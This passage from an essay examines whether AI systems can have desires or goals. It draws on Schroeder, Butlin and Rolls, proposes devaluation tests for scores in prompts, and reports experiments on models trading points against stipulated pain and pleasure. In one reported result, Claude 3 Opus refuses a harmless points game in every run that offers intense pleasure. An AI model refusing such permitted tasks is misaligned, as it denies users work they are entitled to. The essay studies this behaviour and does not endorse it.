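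Tan concludes that the learning signal is what makes something a reward, and that programs in which a critic trains the part that acts can plausibly have desires. But the heroin users still acted, although they reported no pleasure, and the Weather Watchers feel pleasure without acting. Neither example shows that a learning signal would be enough in a creature that didn't act or feel pleasure.

If Schroeder is right, reward used only in training may come closer to involving desire than reward a model sees in its context. Training reward drives learning by changing the network's weights, whereas a score in a frozen language model's context may have almost no effect. But on his theory, the reward itself isn't what is desired. Suppose a grader runs a program's tests and gives a reward of 1 if it passes. The representation that drives the learning is the grader's record that the program passed,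 so the training system as a whole would desire that programs pass their tests. Similarly, the people in Schroeder's own examples desire that their father be happy or that their team win, rather than desiring dopamine.

The theory could also favor rewards in the context. The rewards an RL² network receives change its behavior for the rest of a task, while its weights stay fixed. If that counts as reward-based learning, the network's own representation of the reward drives it. The definition doesn't specify whether a learner must store what it learns in its connections or can keep it in its current activity.

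Critics can object that, on this theory, a creature that could neither move nor feel might still have desires. Schroeder can reply that discoveries are often surprising, but this reply works less well for machines. In the human brain, as Schroeder describes it, the reward signal also acts on regions that control movement, so a strong desire has a strong effect on what a person does. A review of Schroeder's book *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that the signal focuses attention. An optimizer only changes weights, so one can accept Schroeder's theory of human desire without attributing desires to every system that shares one part of the mechanism.

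Haas defends a related theory that to desire an outcome is to assign it either reward or expected value, not necessarily with awareness of doing so. This includes things people want only as a means to something else, such as grinding coffee beans. For a language model, the question would be whether it assigns any value to the score, and knowing which of the two routes a reward takes to reach the network doesn't answer that.

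### Butlin's account of goals

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that reinforcement learning gives a system goals and that ordinary supervised learning does not. Butlin compares AlexNet, which labels images, with DQN, which plays Atari games. DQN's moves affect what it sees next, while AlexNet's labels have no effect on which image comes next. A move that scores nothing may lead to a position where DQN can score a lot, and its training credits the earlier move for those later points.

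Butlin considers a system an agent if its behavior was produced by a learning process that uses information about how outputs affect later inputs and works towards more of some kind of feedback over a whole episode. Since only this history matters, a network trained this way is still an agent after its weights stop changing. A second network that learned to copy the first one's every move by supervised learning is not an agent, and neither is a language model that has learned only to predict text.

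This conflicts with the argument from the three premises. A reward used only in training can give a network a goal even though the network never receives that reward as an input. Adding a score to a text predictor's prompt does not by itself give the predictor a goal.

Systems that learn in context are harder to classify. Butlin says programs for slot-machine problems are generally not agents, because pulling an arm doesn't change the state of the machine. But the RL² network with eleven arms gave up immediate reward to find out which arm was best, and its training favored that choice because the network could use the information. It therefore seems to meet Butlin's condition. An algorithm distillation transformer is a copy made by supervised learning, which counts against it. However, it copies a learning process, and if it carries out that process as it runs, its later actions may have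 the right kind of history within a single context.

Butlin's goals are standards by which a system's behavior succeeds or fails. They are like a heart's function of pumping blood, which doesn't require the heart to have desires. Butlin says the account isn't meant to separate goal-directed behavior from habit, so a system could count as an agent on this account and still fail the devaluation test completely. Rolls, by contrast, asks what currently controls the action.

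Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that artificial learners that search ahead through a model of their environment can, in a reasonable sense, act for reasons. Such a system might also pass a devaluation test, provided its model reflected the outcome's loss of value.

### A devaluation test for prompts

Suppose a model writes advertising slogans for a client. Its prompt contains twelve earlier slogans with scores out of 10. The puns scored about 9, the questions about 5 and the plain statements about 2. The experimenter adds one of three announcements and asks for a new slogan, without showing any more scores. The experimenter repeats this many times, counts how often the model writes each kind of slogan, and compares the counts with those from runs that had no announcement and runs that had no scores.

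The predictions depend on why the scores matter to the model:

| Announcement | Scores are evidence of the client's taste | The prompt said to score highly | The model values points for what they bring | The model values high numbers for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points no longer count | Puns | No preference | No preference | Puns |
| Lower is better, including for the old scores | Plain statements | Plain statements | Plain statements | Puns |
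| Every new slogan will get a 9 | Puns | No preference | No preference | No preference |

"No preference" means the scores no longer favor any style, so the model should return to writing as it does without them. The test can distinguish evidence from the other explanations because a client who loved puns yesterday probably still loves them, even if the points have stopped counting.

The test can't show whether a model is following an instruction to earn points or values the points for what they bring, because the predicted behavior is the same. A rat that has eaten its fill hasn't been told to stop pressing the lever, but a model can read "points no longer count" as a new instruction. A model trained to follow instructions would comply even if it had never cared about the points.

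Failing the test is also ambiguous. A model might keep writing puns because it treats the old scores as evidence, because it values high numbers, or because it is copying the examples. A model that hardly reacts to flipped scores may not be using the numbers at all, in which case there is no reason to ask whether it values them.

A better test would leave out the instruction to earn points. The experimenter could give the model a document to edit and let it discover that an unrelated action, such as opening a certain file, adds to a points counter. Each time the model opened the file, it would use up a step needed for editing. Suppose the model learned to open the file anyway, learned a different action when the file stopped adding points, and gave up both when it found out that the points had become worthless. Obedience would then be a poor explanation. The model might still be imitating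 the many people in its training text who play for points.

Iwan Williams suggests an experiment that doesn't require telling the model it has been rewarded. The model chooses among three buttons without knowing what they do. One pushes its activations in the positive direction along an axis that might encode valence, one pushes them in the negative direction, and one does nothing. The model then chooses again without writing anything in between, so it can't judge its state from its own text. If the axis encodes valence, the model should tend to repeat the positive button and avoid the negative one. It should also try harder to move in the positive direction if it starts from a negative state, as an animal in severe pain tries harder to get a painkiller.

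### Points, money and primary reinforcers

Money is a secondary reinforcer because people can exchange it for food, comfort and other things they already want. Points in a video game usually can't be exchanged for anything, yet people work hard for them. Rolls's list of primary reinforcers may explain why, because it includes reputation and solving intellectual problems, and a high score can be a sign of both. If that explanation is right, points should lose much of their appeal once a player learns that the score counter is broken.

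A secondary reinforcer gets its effect from being associated with another reinforcer, so a score can't be one for a model that has no other reinforcers. A language model's training text often puts "10 out of 10" near words of praise and pride, but associating a score with the word "pride" doesn't associate it with anything the model finds rewarding.

An RL² network may not need a secondary reinforcer, because its training directly built a tendency to increase its reward input. If that input is a reinforcer, it is a primary one, and training plays the role that Rolls gives to genes. For a language model, the most plausible basis for a secondary reinforcer is success at tasks, which reinforcement learning may have taught it to pursue. A score would then be reinforcing as a sign of success. But a model that uses scores only as evidence would also respond to signs of success, so an experimenter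 would still have to determine whether the score is a reinforcer or only evidence.

Haas describes a proposal by Juechems and Summerfield that might loosen the requirement for a primary reinforcer. They suggest that people set themselves goals, such as getting married or going to graduate school, and that the brain calculates reward from how far they still have to go. For someone who has decided to reach 100 points, getting to 90 could be rewarding even if the points can't be exchanged for anything. A model told to reach 100 could calculate the same distance, but that wouldn't show that it wants to reach 100, because a navigation program also calculates the distance to a destination without being thought to want to arrive. The proposal also still includes evolved rewards in people, such as food and water, and adds goals to them.

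Williams's buttons could help test whether a score can become a secondary reinforcer. Each time the model pressed the positive button, the experimenter would also show it a meaningless symbol. The experimenter would then turn off the steering and offer new buttons, one of which produced only the symbol. If the model learned to press that one, the symbol would have become reinforcing by association. A second symbol, shown equally often with the button that does nothing, would control for familiarity.

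### Trading points against pain and pleasure

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, tested whether models would give up points to avoid stipulated pain or gain stipulated pleasure. They told each model to choose 1, 2 or 3, that it would receive that many points, and that its goal was to get the most points. In one version, choosing 3 also brought "a momentary feeling of pain". In the other, choosing 2 brought a feeling of pleasure. They gave the intensity either as a number from 1 to 10 or in words, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" pain or "exhilarating" pleasure.

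They tested nine models, with 50 runs at each intensity. When the prompt mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, every model chose 3 in all 50 runs. A trade-off meant that most answers switched away from 3 once the intensity passed some level. Four models made at least one:

| Model | Pain, in numbers | Pain, in words | Pleasure, in numbers | Pleasure, in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
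| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o mini | No | No | No | Yes |

Some of the switches were sharp. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each extra point on the numerical pain scale multiplied the odds of choosing 3 by 0.06. Starting from a 50% chance, where the odds are 1, one more point of pain would give:

0.06 / (1 + 0.06) ≈ 0.06

The chance of choosing 3 would fall from 50% to about 6%. For GPT-4o, the multiplier was 0.2, so the chance would fall to about 17%. For the small model LLaMA 3.1 8B, the multiplier was 0.90, so the chance would fall only to about 47%.

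Other results look less like trade-offs. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every intensity and almost always preferred points to pleasure. Keeling and colleagues suggest that safety training makes some models avoid any mention of pain, and that helpfulness training makes some stick to the user's stated goal. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in all 50 runs that offered "extremely intense" pleasure, and one refusal mentioned addictive substances. Command R+ gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating", perhaps because it didn't treat that word as the top of the scale.

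Keeling and colleagues take the models' perfect scores when no pain or pleasure was involved to show that points motivated them. But the prompt included an instruction to get points, so those scores may show only that the models followed it. It is more interesting that the models avoided pain, because nobody told them to and it went against the stated goal. But the prompt introduced the pain with the word "However", which suggests that the pain ought to count against choosing 3. A useful control would replace the pain with a flash of light, also ranked from 1 to 10. If a model gave up points to avoid a bright flash as well, its choices would show little about pain.

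No pain or pleasure followed the choice either, so the game tests the response to a promised outcome and can't show reinforcement. A prompt that promises a tip has the same limitation if no payment arrives. Keeling and colleagues offer the modest interpretation that a model may represent how strongly pain and pleasure motivate people without being motivated by them itself. They also consider it possible that these representations do motivate the model, and suggest that studying its internal workings could help decide between the two interpretations.

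In a 2026 experiment by Ren and colleagues, which Williams describes, models repeatedly chose among four doors and were given what was behind the one they chose. Two doors held images that the researchers had made and that models strongly preferred or strongly disliked. The other two held ordinary pleasant and unpleasant material. Over several turns, the models settled on the door with the images they strongly preferred.

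Williams objects that the images are only stimuli and don't directly change the model's state, so the experiment can't show that a model acts in order to change its own state. But food is also a stimulus, and Rolls's definition of a reinforcer requires only that an outcome change later actions because it followed an earlier one. The models' choices of door appear to meet that condition. To test whether the images are also goals, an experimenter could adapt the method of feeding a rat until it stops eating. The experimenter would show the model the same images repeatedly, check whether it still prefers them, and then see which door it chooses.
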